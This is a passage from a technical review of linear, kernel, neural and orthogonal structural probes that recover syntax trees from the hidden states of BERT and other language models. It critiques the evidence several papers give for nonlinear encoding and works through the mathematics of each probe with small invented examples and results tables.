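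Flat linear probes also work on trees of this kind. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to find paths through small binary trees, and trained probes to predict the distances between nodes from the models' vectors. The probes use flat distance in at most five dimensions, which cannot represent a branching tree exactly. Even so, in the middle and later layers of a model with 14 billion parameters, the predictions correlated well with the true distances, including on trees deeper than those used in training. Removing the six dimensions that the distance and depth probes had identified reduced the model's accuracy about as much as removing the six main directions of variation in its reasoning text. The results show that a flat probe can find a tree that the model appears to use, but they do not show whether a hyperbolic probe would fit better, because Dawes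 and colleagues did not try one.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how tree-like the raw distances between vectors are in ten open models, without using a probe. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the statistic adds the distances within the two pairs, then takes half the difference between the two largest sums. The result is always 0 in a tree. Yang and colleagues divide it by the largest distance between any two points, and report medians of about 0.995 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 to 0.68 in the last layers. They conclude that the last layers are more tree-like.

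Those values cannot be correct under the paper's definition, because the statistic cannot exceed 0.5. (By the triangle inequality, the second-largest sum is at least half the largest, and the largest is at most twice the greatest distance.) The layer pattern is therefore hard to rely on. Even a correct measurement would not show whether the vectors encode syntax. If their squared distances matched the distances in a tree perfectly, their plain distances would be the square roots of the tree distances. For four words in a chain, the three sums would then be 2, 2.73 and 2.83 instead of 2, 4 and 4, so the two largest would differ and the statistic would not be 0.

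Recent work on syntax itself has kept the squared Euclidean distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues used it in 2025 for both the structural probe and the Polar Probe, and Chen and Chin used it in 2026 at rank 64, the same rank as the Poincaré probe.

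## Replacing the distance with a kernel

White and colleagues' kernel probe keeps the matrix $B$ of the 2019 probe but uses a kernel to measure the distance between the projected vectors. Its best version, which uses the radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages tested. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. The experiment cannot show this, because for any given matrix the RBF distance puts the word pairs in the same order as the Euclidean distance, so the linear probe could have produced exactly the same trees.

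### Distances from a kernel

Metric learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a distance function to examples of how far apart things should be. The 2019 probe does this with the squared distance $(h_i-h_j)^T A\,(h_i-h_j)$, where $A = B^TB$, and training fits $A$ so that the distances match those in the trees. White and colleagues could therefore use the field's standard tools, including kernels.

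A kernel $\kappa(x,y)$ is a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The simplest is the dot product $x \cdot y$. More elaborate kernels equal the dot product of two longer vectors, $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$, which contain nonlinear combinations of the original numbers. The "kernel trick" is to compute $\kappa$ directly, without writing out $\phi$, which can save a lot of work. For example, if $\phi$ contained all products of five numbers from an input of 256, it would have about $10^{10}$ entries (Schölkopf and Smola, 2007).

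Distances work the same way, as Schölkopf, in *The Kernel Trick for Distances*, showed. Multiplying out the squared distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ leaves only kernel values:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert^2 = \kappa(x,x) - 2\kappa(x,y) + \kappa(y,y).$$

With the dot product as the kernel, the formula gives the ordinary squared distance. For a small nonlinear example, suppose $B$ reduces each word to a single number $x$ and the kernel is $(xy+\tfrac12)^2$. For two words at −2 and 2, the formula gives $20.25 - 24.5 + 20.25 = 16$. Mapping each word to the point $(x^2, x)$ gives the same squared distance, since $(4,-2)$ and $(4,2)$ are 4 apart.

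Not every function is suitable, because a squared distance must never be negative. It is enough for the kernel to be positive semidefinite, which means that

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,\kappa(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

for any points $x_i$ and any weights $c_i$. With two points and the weights 1 and −1, this sum is the squared distance itself.

### Four kernels and two penalties

White and colleagues compared the linear kernel with three others. In the table, $x$ and $y$ stand for the projected vectors $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$.

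| Kernel | $\kappa(x,y)$ | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x\cdot y$ | none |
| Polynomial | $(x\cdot y + c)^d$ | $c \ge 0$, $d$ a positive whole number |
| Sigmoid | $\tanh(a\,x\cdot y + b)$ | $a$ and $b$ positive |
| RBF | $\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)$ | $\sigma$ |

The linear kernel gives the 2019 probe. The RBF kernel is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

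Training adjusts only the matrix, so the number of trained parameters is the same for all four kernels. Multilingual BERT represents each word as 768 numbers, so a matrix with 64 rows has 49,152 entries whichever kernel is used. White and colleagues chose kernels for this reason. A neural network would also be nonlinear, but its many extra parameters would make the comparison with the linear probe unfair.

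The kernel probe is less flexible than the RBF kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space suggests. A support vector machine, the best-known kernel method, trains weights in that space, but the kernel probe trains only $B$, which is applied before the kernel. Adjusting $\sigma$ adds no flexibility either, since halving it has the same effect on the distances as doubling every entry of $B$.

White and colleagues also added one of two penalties to the training loss. The Frobenius penalty is the sum of the squares of all entries in $A$ and keeps those entries small. The trace penalty is the sum of the diagonal of $A$, which equals the sum of the squares of all entries in $B$, and encourages a low rank. If $A$ multiplies squared lengths by 2 in each of two perpendicular directions, the trace is 4 and the Frobenius penalty is 8. If $A$ instead uses a factor of 4 in one direction and drops the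 other, the trace is still 4 but the Frobenius penalty rises to 16, so only the Frobenius penalty discourages dropping a dimension.

### Results in six languages

The vectors came from the final layer of multilingual BERT, and the trees from Universal Dependencies. For each language, White and colleagues took the first 12,000 training sentences, or all of them if there were fewer, and trained on 80% of them. Each cell gives UUAS in per cent, then DSpr.

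| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 / 0.674 | 50.10 / 0.575 | 43.14 / 0.450 | 60.99 / 0.694 |
| English | 57.96 / 0.738 | 59.67 / 0.764 | 41.62 / 0.615 | 62.77 / 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90 / 0.756 | 57.12 / 0.740 | 53.14 / 0.620 | 63.08 / 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63 / 0.703 | 67.58 / 0.697 | 44.48 / 0.373 | 71.87 / 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52 / 0.512 | 54.43 / 0.578 | 44.30 / 0.384 | 56.96 / 0.538 |
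| Turkish | 58.87 / 0.678 | 55.29 / 0.642 | 51.77 / 0.556 | 61.67 / 0.684 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, with gains ranging from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil, all statistically significant. DSpr rose in Basque, Tamil and Turkish but fell in English, Finnish and Korean. The polynomial kernel beat the linear one only in English and Tamil, where it also had the highest DSpr of any kernel. The sigmoid kernel performed worst in every language.

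White and colleagues reasoned that the particular form of the RBF kernel must matter, because the other kernels should also have helped if nonlinearity in general were responsible for the improvement. They attributed the improvement to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization", but did not say whether the linear probe was also regularized. If it was not, some of the gain may be due to regularization.

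The other problem is that the sigmoid kernel does not always give a valid distance. White and colleagues state that it is positive semidefinite when $a$ and $b$ are both positive. Take two words with the projected values 1 and 3, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. The squared distance is then

$$\tanh 1.1 - 2\tanh 3.1 + \tanh 9.1 = 0.80 - 1.99 + 1.00 = -0.19.$$

A probe whose squared distances can be negative may do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with how BERT encodes syntax.

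### The same matrix gives the same tree

For the RBF kernel, $\kappa(x,x)$ and $\kappa(y,y)$ are always 1. If $s = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2$ is the flat squared distance between two words, the RBF squared distance is

$$d_{\text{RBF}}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{s}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It depends on nothing except $s$, and it always increases with $s$. For $\sigma^2 = \tfrac12$:

| Flat squared distance | RBF squared distance |
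|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.9999 |

The gaps shrink but the order never changes, and both the spanning tree and DSpr depend only on the order. One could take the trained English RBF probe, remove the exponential and measure flat distances with the same matrix. UUAS would still be 62.77% and DSpr 0.721. (The only exception is rounding. At this $\sigma$, a computer that works with 32-bit numbers stores every flat squared distance above about 17 as exactly 2, which creates ties between distant pairs.)

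The linear probe can produce every tree that the RBF probe can, so the RBF result is evidence that a linear map can recover 62.77% of the links. The higher score means that training found a better matrix. BERT may well encode some syntax nonlinearly, but the RBF probe could not detect it. The same reasoning does not apply to the hyperbolic distance, because it also depends on how far the words are from the origin.

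The argument does not cover the polynomial and sigmoid kernels either. There $\kappa(x,x)$ changes with the length of $x$, so two pairs at the same flat distance can end up at different kernel distances. The polynomial kernel from the earlier example, applied to three words at −2, 1 and 2, even changes the tree:

| Pair | Flat squared distance | Polynomial squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 10 |
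| −2 and 1 | 9 | 18 |
| −2 and 2 | 16 | 16 |

The spanning tree attaches the word at −2 to the word at 1 under the flat distance, but to the word at 2 under the polynomial distance. A consistent gain from the polynomial kernel would therefore have been much better evidence of nonlinear encoding than the gain from the RBF kernel, but it scored lower than the linear kernel in four of the six languages.

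### What a bounded distance does to training

The RBF squared distance never reaches 2, so the probe cannot fit the tree distance of any pair that is two or more arcs apart. At best, it can put linked words at a distance of exactly 1 and push all other pairs as far apart as possible. With $\sigma^2 = \tfrac12$, a distance of 1 corresponds to a flat squared distance of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The loss printed in the paper fits the plain distance rather than its square, but the target is the same, since 1 is its own square and neither the distance nor its square can reach 2.

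Distant pairs also have almost no influence on the matrix. When the flat squared distance $s$ increases slightly, the RBF squared distance increases by $2e^{-s}$ times as much. This factor is 0.74 for $s = 1$ and 0.013 for $s = 5$. In the 2019 loss the factor is 1 at every distance, so a pair ten arcs apart counts as much as a linked pair. Only 19 of the 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence are linked.

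An invented example shows how this can change the outcome. Two matrices, $B_1$ and $B_2$, give the following squared distances for three pairs of words.

| Pair | True distance | Flat, $B_1$ | Flat, $B_2$ | RBF, $B_1$ | RBF, $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Two arcs apart | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Ten arcs apart | 10 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
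| Total error | | 1.1 | 3.0 | 9.05 | 8.54 |

$B_1$ gives the exact distance for the distant pair but places the two unlinked words closer together than the linked ones, which may put a wrong link in the tree. $B_2$ gives the correct distances for the near pairs but not for the distant pair. The flat loss is lower for $B_1$, and the RBF loss is lower for $B_2$. Both matrices are linear maps available to the linear probe.

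White and colleagues suggest that the limit on the distance and the vanishing gradient may be why their probe does better on UUAS than on DSpr. These two facts are also enough to explain the gain in UUAS, without any nonlinear encoding. Similarly, the choice between plain and squared distances in 2019 affected the scores only through training.

### Changing only the loss

If the gain comes from training, a linear probe should also improve when its loss concentrates on the links. A year before the kernel probe, Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried a spanning-tree loss that does this. It raised a linear probe's UUAS in English by 11.1 points, more than twice the 4.8 points that the RBF kernel added.

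The two experiments are easy to compare because White and colleagues followed the earlier design. They used the same model, layer, treebank release and limit of 12,000 sentences, and all six of their languages are among the nine used in 2020. The RBF kernel raised UUAS in every language, which the new loss did not. The kernel lowered DSpr in only three of the six languages, whereas the new loss lowered it in every language, with particularly low values in Arabic and Japanese.

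A probe trained on the new loss only has to mark each pair of words as "near" or "far", which is why its DSpr drops. The RBF probe is between this probe and the 2019 one. If the flat squared distances were exactly proportional to the tree distances, at 0.69 per arc, the RBF probe's squared distances for one to four arcs would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each extra arc adds less distance, but the probe still distinguishes two arcs from three, which would explain why its DSpr drops less.

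A reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that with a tree built into the training loss, one can no longer ask whether the probe discovers trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the 2019 probe learns from the same trees, merely converted into distances. The objection has some force for the original hypothesis, which concerns the distances between all pairs of words. It matters less for linear readability, because the probe maps $h$ to $Bh$ with a single matrix under either loss.

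However, a probe can find more correct links by relying on meaning rather than syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but the trees stayed the same. With the 2020 loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so the probe must have relied partly on which words tend to go together in meaning. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that had only context-free word vectors and positions. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that the fall may be a weakness of the probe more than of the models, since the probe had never seen invented words in training. The RBF probe has not been tested this way, and its extra links could also depend on meaning.

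### The comparison with attention

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. An attention head determines how much each word's next vector draws on the other words in the sentence. It multiplies the vectors by two trained matrices, the key matrix $K$ and the query matrix $Q$, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(Kh_i)\cdot(Qh_j)}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

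where $m$ is the number of dimensions after the multiplication.

To connect the two formulas, White and colleagues put $B$ in place of both $K$ and $Q$ and assume that every projected vector has length 1. Then $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, and with $\sigma^2 = \sqrt m$ the RBF kernel becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sqrt m}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

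The first factor on the right is a constant, so the kernel is proportional to the attention weight. White and colleagues infer that the syntax in BERT's vectors has a form that attention can use directly. They probed the final layer, which no attention head reads, but they argue that BERT's skip connections carry most of the information from each layer to the next, so the final vectors should be similar to the earlier ones.

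The derivation is not a reason to prefer the RBF kernel to the flat distance. If the projected vectors have length 1, the flat squared distance is $2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, which ranks the pairs in the same order as the attention weights. The tree depends only on this order, so for recovering the tree, the linear probe resembles attention as closely as the RBF probe does.

The assumption about length also conflicts with the training target. In BERT's heads $m$ is 64, so $\sigma^2$ would be 8. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so their RBF squared distance would be at most $2 - 2e^{-4/16} = 0.44$, and the probe could not place even linked words at their target distance of 1. Longer vectors of equal length would avoid the conflict and still give the proportionality, but training does not make the lengths equal.

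In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) tested the connection with attention more directly. They trained a probe with exactly the form of an attention head, including separate key and query matrices, to assign probabilities to directed trees. They measured, in bits, how much the vectors reduce the uncertainty about a sentence's tree. They used a much larger network to estimate the total, which was 31.2 bits for an average English sentence. The attention-shaped probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from layer 7 of BERT. A version that used one matrix as both key and query, modelled on the earlier structural probes, extracted only 23 bits.

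BERT's vectors therefore do suit an attention head, but the advantage came from having two matrices, and the RBF probe has only one. Two matrices can represent the direction of an arc, which no symmetric distance can. Pimentel and colleagues also checked the attention heads that BERT learned in its own training. None produced weights that looked much like a syntax tree, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses the available syntax in this way.

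### Applying the function to each word

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe, because it was unclear to them how it computes the distance between two words. They designed a simpler version that applies a nonlinear function to each projected vector separately and then takes the flat distance:

$$d(h_i,h_j) = \lVert\phi(Bh_i) - \phi(Bh_j)\rVert.$$

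Their polynomial function squares every coordinate, their sigmoid function takes the tanh of every coordinate, and their RBF function is $\exp(-\lVert Bh\rVert^2/2)$. They trained the probes on an English treebank and reported UUAS for every layer of two sizes of BERT. The RBF probe scored higher than the other two nonlinear probes in every layer. On the last layer, it scored 69.71% for the smaller BERT and 60.77% for the larger, while the linear probe scored 66.65% and 60.10%.

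The RBF formula gives a single number for each word, which is hard to reconcile with the scores. If all words lie on a line, the spanning tree is a chain that joins neighbouring points, so no word can have more than two links. In "The dog chased a cat yesterday", where three words depend on "chased", such a chain could contain at most four of the five links. An average of almost 70% would then require very few other errors. Pal and Pawar may well have applied the function to each coordinate instead.

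The order-preservation argument fails for both readings. If the function gives each word a single number, that number depends only on the length of the word's projected vector, so two words whose vectors are far apart can receive the same number. If the function acts on each coordinate, 2 and −2 become equal. This probe is therefore properly nonlinear, so its gain, unlike the 2021 result, could reflect nonlinear encoding. But the gain is 3.1 points on one model and 0.7 on the other, in one language, and Pal and Pawar report neither a significance test nor DSpr.

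### Neural networks in place of kernels

Other researchers have accepted the larger parameter count and used neural networks as probes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, trained two- and three-layer distance probes on the larger BERT. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the three-layer probe has more than two million weights. These probes predicted distances better than the linear one, as expected from their size.

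Tucker and colleagues therefore also tested whether BERT uses the information that the probes find. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "was" if only the dog falls and "were" if the woman saw both fall. They adjusted the word vectors step by step until the probe's output matched the tree for one of these readings, then passed the adjusted vectors through the remaining layers. When they used the three-layer probe to adjust vectors in layers 6 to 14 toward the tree for the plural reading, plural verbs became significantly more probable. The linear distance probe also shifted the predictions in the right direction, but less effectively than the deeper probes.

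This is better evidence for nonlinear encoding than the RBF result, because a network can change the order of the distances and because the test involves BERT's own predictions. It is not conclusive, because Tucker and colleagues compared the networks only with a linear probe trained on the 2019 loss. In a version of BERT fine-tuned for question answering, the probes recovered syntax just as well, but changing the vectors had no consistent effect on the answers.

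How one trains a network probe also matters. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) used three-layer probes and masked a random share of each vector during training, so that the probe could not rely on only a few dimensions. With more masking, changes to the vectors typically had larger effects on the model's predictions.

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes probes that parse a sentence word by word using vectors from GPT-2, which reads from left to right. At each step, the probe either links two words in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. One version calculates the probabilities of these actions from the distances and depths of the 2019 probes. Another passes the two word vectors through a small neural network, and it predicted both the actions and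 the resulting trees better. Eisape and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's syntax is "not necessarily geometry-based". However, besides being nonlinear, the network receives the full vectors and can treat the two words differently, so the result does not show that nonlinearity caused the improvement.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used the network version because, unlike most structural probes, it works on incomplete sentences. In 2026, Vigneaux et al. and Chen and Chin still used the linear probe for complete sentences.

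## Separating syntax from other structure with an orthogonal probe

Limisiewicz and Mareček designed the orthogonal probe to find where a word vector encodes syntax, rather than to recover more of it. The probe splits the matrix of the 2019 structural probe into a rotation, which several tasks can share, and a scaling vector. In layer 16 of the larger BERT, the dimensions used for syntax did not overlap with those used for a hierarchy of word meanings. When trained on syntax alone, the probe is as linear as the original and scores almost as well.

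### A rotation and a scaling vector

Every square matrix is a product of three simpler ones:

$$B = U D V^T.$$

This is the singular value decomposition. $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing lengths or angles. $D$ is diagonal, so it scales each coordinate separately. Applying $B$ to a vector therefore rotates it, stretches or shrinks it along the new axes, and rotates it again.

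The second rotation makes no difference to the probe. With $x = h_i - h_j$, the squared distance is

$$\lVert Bx\rVert^2 = x^T V D\,U^TU\,D V^T x = x^T V D^2 V^T x = \lVert DV^Tx\rVert^2,$$

because $U^TU$ is the identity matrix. Limisiewicz and Mareček drop $U$ and write the diagonal of $D$ as a scaling vector $\bar d$. The distance then becomes a weighted sum over the new axes $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which are the columns of $V$:

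$$\lVert \bar d \odot V^T(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \sum_k \bar d_k^{\,2}\,\big(v_k\cdot(h_i-h_j)\big)^2.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A dimension whose scaling number is 0 does not affect the distance. The depth probe changes in the same way, with $h_i$ in place of the difference.

For an invented example with word vectors of only two numbers, take

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^T = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar d = (2.83,\ 1.41).$$

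Here $V^T$ is a rotation by 45 degrees and $U$ a quarter turn. If two word vectors differ by $(1, 0)$, the steps are:

| Step | Result | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the word vectors | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Rotate with $V^T$ | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 |
| Multiply by the scaling vector | (2, −1) | 5 |
| Rotate with $U$ | (1, 2) | 5 |

The last row is what $B$ gives directly. The orthogonal probe stops one row earlier, with the same squared distance of 5.

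### Nothing lost or gained for a single task

Every 2019 probe is equivalent to a rotation and a scaling vector, and every such pair defines a matrix $DV^T$ that a 2019 probe could have used. A 2019 probe of rank 64 corresponds to a scaling vector with at most 64 nonzero entries. With a single task, the two probes can therefore make the same predictions, and a good score for the orthogonal probe is evidence of linear readability in the same sense as a good score for the 2019 probe.

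Counting parameters confirms this. A full-rank $B$ for the larger BERT has 1,048,576 entries, but the distances depend only on the symmetric matrix $B^TB$, which has 524,800 independent entries. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 degrees of freedom, and the scaling vector adds 1,024, which also gives 524,800. Limisiewicz and Mareček point out that their probe has fewer degrees of freedom than the original. This is true of the stored matrix, but the only parameters removed are those of $U$, which does not affect the predictions.

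### Training several tasks together

The benefit comes from using one rotation $V$ for several tasks, with a separate scaling vector for each. Suppose that, in the example, the scaling vector is (2.83, 0) for syntax and (0, 1.41) for word meaning. The two words are then 4 apart in syntax and 1 apart in meaning. In the original coordinates, both tasks depend on both numbers, since one uses their sum and the other their difference, but the rotation gives each task its own dimension.

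Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on all 24 layers of the larger BERT with sentences from an English treebank. They used four kinds of structure, each with a distance task and a depth task:

- **Syntax:** the dependency trees of Universal Dependencies.
- **Word hierarchy:** WordNet's tree of general and specific words. The distance task covers only pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs.
- **Position:** the place of a word in the sentence, and the number of places between two words.
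- **Random trees:** a control task, in which the trees have nothing to do with the sentences.

Each training batch belongs to one task and adjusts the shared rotation and that task's scaling vector. For a distance task $o$ and a sentence of $n$ words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert\bar d_o\odot V^T(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big| + \lambda_O\Big(\lVert V^TV-I\rVert_F^2+\lVert VV^T-I\rVert_F^2\Big) + \lambda_S\lVert\bar d_o\rVert_1.$$

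The first term is the 2019 loss. The second keeps $V$ orthogonal, since both differences are zero only for an orthogonal matrix. The subscript $F$ means squaring all the entries and adding them up. Without this penalty, the scaling numbers would be a poor measure of each dimension's importance. In the example, one could double the first row of $V^T$ and halve the 2.83 to 1.41 without changing any distances, but the first dimension would then look no more important than the second. The doubled row makes each of the two differences contribute 9 to the penalty, which discourages this rescaling. Limisiewicz and Mareček set $\lambda_O$ to 0.05 and found that values ten times larger or smaller led to the same results.

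The third term is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the scaling numbers, which pushes the less useful ones towards 0. It is off by default. When Limisiewicz and Mareček used it, they switched it on only after $V$ had become nearly orthogonal, so that it would not weaken the orthogonality constraint early in training.

Even without the sparsity penalty, most of the scaling numbers shrank to almost zero. For syntactic distance on layer 16, these ended up between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-30}$. Limisiewicz and Mareček count a dimension as selected if its scaling number is above $10^{-4}$, but any threshold between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-3}$ would select nearly the same dimensions.

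Sharing the rotation across tasks restricts the probe, whereas the decomposition itself does not. The probe has to compute every task's distances from the same set of perpendicular directions, so any two directions selected for different tasks are either identical or at right angles. If the best single direction for syntax were at 45 degrees to the best one for word hierarchy, the joint probe could not use both.

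### Why decomposing separate probes is not enough

Limisiewicz and Mareček explain that training an ordinary 2019 probe for each task and decomposing the matrices afterwards would not allow the same comparison, because each matrix would have its own $V$. Dimension 5 of the syntax probe and dimension 5 of the word-hierarchy probe would then be different directions in BERT's vector space, so counting the dimensions the two tasks share would make no sense. Training one ordinary matrix on all tasks does not help either, because it yields a single scaling vector, which cannot show which dimensions each task needs.

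One can still compare the subspaces as wholes. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* does this for separately trained probes in different languages, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The smaller the average angle between two languages' subspaces, the better a probe trained on one language tended to work on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for UUAS. The same measurement would show how close the subspaces for syntax and word hierarchy are, but not how many individual dimensions serve both tasks.

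### Scores on real and random trees

The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true values, each for the best layer. The correlations are measured on new sentences for real structures and on the training sentences for random trees. Anything the probe gets right about the random trees, beyond general properties of trees, must be memorized.

| Task | 2019 probe | Orthogonal, one task | Orthogonal, all eight tasks |
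|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| Syntax, depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Word hierarchy, distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Word hierarchy, depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Position, distance | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Position, depth | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Random trees, distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Random trees, depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Average of real minus average of random | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

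For syntactic distance, the difference between the first two columns is not statistically significant. UUAS is also nearly equal, at 82.29% for the 2019 probe and 82.47% for the orthogonal one on layer 15. Similar results are expected because the two probes can make the same predictions.

The rotation is essential. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained only a scaling vector on BERT's original coordinates, the correlation for syntactic distance was just 0.513. BERT's syntax therefore lies along directions that combine many of the 1,024 numbers in each vector.

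The last row measures how much better a probe does on real structure than on random trees. This gap rises from 0.673 to 0.726 because the real scores fall slightly and the random scores fall further. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that orthogonal probes are less vulnerable to memorization. But 0.040 of the 0.053 gain already appears when training on a single task, where the orthogonal probe could have memorized just as much as the 2019 probe. That part of the gain must come from how training proceeds, for example when it stops, and might be possible for a 2019 probe too.

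Joint training reduces what the probe can memorize. Eight separate probes have about 4.2 million degrees of freedom in total, while the joint probe has 531,968 by Limisiewicz and Mareček's formula (the paper gives 523,766, apparently an error). This far stronger restriction adds only 0.013 to the gain.

The correlation for random distances is still about 0.2 in every version. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the probes learn some properties common to all trees, such as the fact that two words linked to the same third word are two arcs apart.

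### How many dimensions each task needs

When trained on one task at a time without a sparsity penalty, the probe kept 189 dimensions for syntactic distance and 399 for random distances. Setting the others to 0 hardly changed the correlations. The table also shows the results with a weak and a strong sparsity penalty, and after removing a random half of the selected dimensions.

| Task | No penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Half removed |
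|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, distance | 189 (0.842) | 76 (0.835) | 14 (0.746) | 0.741 |
| Syntax, depth | 137 (0.858) | 26 (0.856) | 1 (0.822) | 0.700 |
| Word hierarchy, distance | 263 (0.805) | 92 (0.792) | 52 (0.737) | 0.722 |
| Word hierarchy, depth | 19 (0.884) | 19 (0.875) | 10 (0.836) | 0.784 |
| Position, distance | 98 (0.979) | 38 (0.978) | 11 (0.970) | 0.627 |
| Position, depth | 20 (0.983) | 11 (0.982) | 3 (0.981) | 0.526 |
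| Random trees, distance | 399 (0.222) | 116 (0.208) | 13 (0.155) | 0.208 |

*Number of dimensions, with the rank correlation in brackets.*

Along a single direction in BERT's vector space, the square of a word's coordinate ranks the words of a sentence by syntactic depth almost as well as the full probe does. Syntactic distance needs more dimensions, because one number per word cannot represent a branching tree.

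The dimension counts are not fixed properties of BERT. For syntactic distance, 76 dimensions do almost as well as 189, which fits the 2019 finding that accuracy stops rising at a rank of 64 or 128. Comparing tasks is more informative. Positional information is concentrated in a few dimensions, and removing half of them at random greatly reduces performance. Distance in the word hierarchy is spread more widely. Removing half of its dimensions lowers the correlation only from 0.805 to 0.722, and the strong penalty still leaves 52 of them.

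### Which dimensions the tasks share

For each pair of tasks, Limisiewicz and Mareček counted the dimensions that the jointly trained probe selected for both. The next table gives their counts for the distance tasks on layer 16. The last column shows how many dimensions the two tasks would share on average if each task's dimensions were chosen at random from the 1,024. For syntax and word hierarchy, this is 126 × 131 / 1,024, or about 16.

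| Pair of distance tasks | Dimensions selected | Shared | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and word hierarchy | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Syntax and position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Word hierarchy and position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Syntax and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| Position and random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

Syntax and word hierarchy share no dimensions. If the choices were random and independent, the probability of this would be less than one in ten million. This is only a rough comparison, because joint training chooses the directions for all the tasks together, but nothing in the loss penalizes two tasks for sharing a dimension. The shared rotation allows only identical or perpendicular directions, but it does not seem to have forced the two tasks to use separate dimensions. If it had, joint training should have lowered the scores considerably,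 but the correlations for these two tasks fell by only about 0.01.

Syntax and position share more than twice as many dimensions as expected. According to Limisiewicz and Mareček, this is because one can often guess a dependency from word order. The overlap also fits the 2019 probe's tendency to link nearby words. The probe doesn't show whether BERT represents syntax, word order or something that correlates with both in the 23 shared dimensions. Position and random trees overlap even more, which suggests that the probe memorizes random trees partly by the words' positions in the sentence.

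The separation of syntax and word hierarchy depends on the layer:

| Layer | Syntax dimensions | Word-hierarchy dimensions | Shared | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

The separation is almost complete on layer 6, where the word-hierarchy probe works best, and on layer 16, where the syntax probe works best. On the first layer, the overlap is only slightly smaller than expected by chance, and on the last layer there is no separation.

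Even on layer 16, a lack of shared dimensions does not make the two kinds of information independent. Height and weight are separate axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to be heavier. A word's coordinates on the syntax dimensions might likewise help to predict its coordinates on the word-hierarchy dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček claim only that BERT encodes the two tree structures separately, not that its syntactic and lexical information are uncorrelated, and they add that other annotations might produce an overlap. "Word meaning" here also covers only how nouns and verbs are arranged in WordNet.

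The method separates different kinds of structure but does not distinguish one grammatical relation from another. The distance task ignores labels, so a dimension selected for syntax may be used for both subjects and objects. The Polar Probe instead uses perpendicular directions to distinguish the labels of arcs.

### What the probe costs

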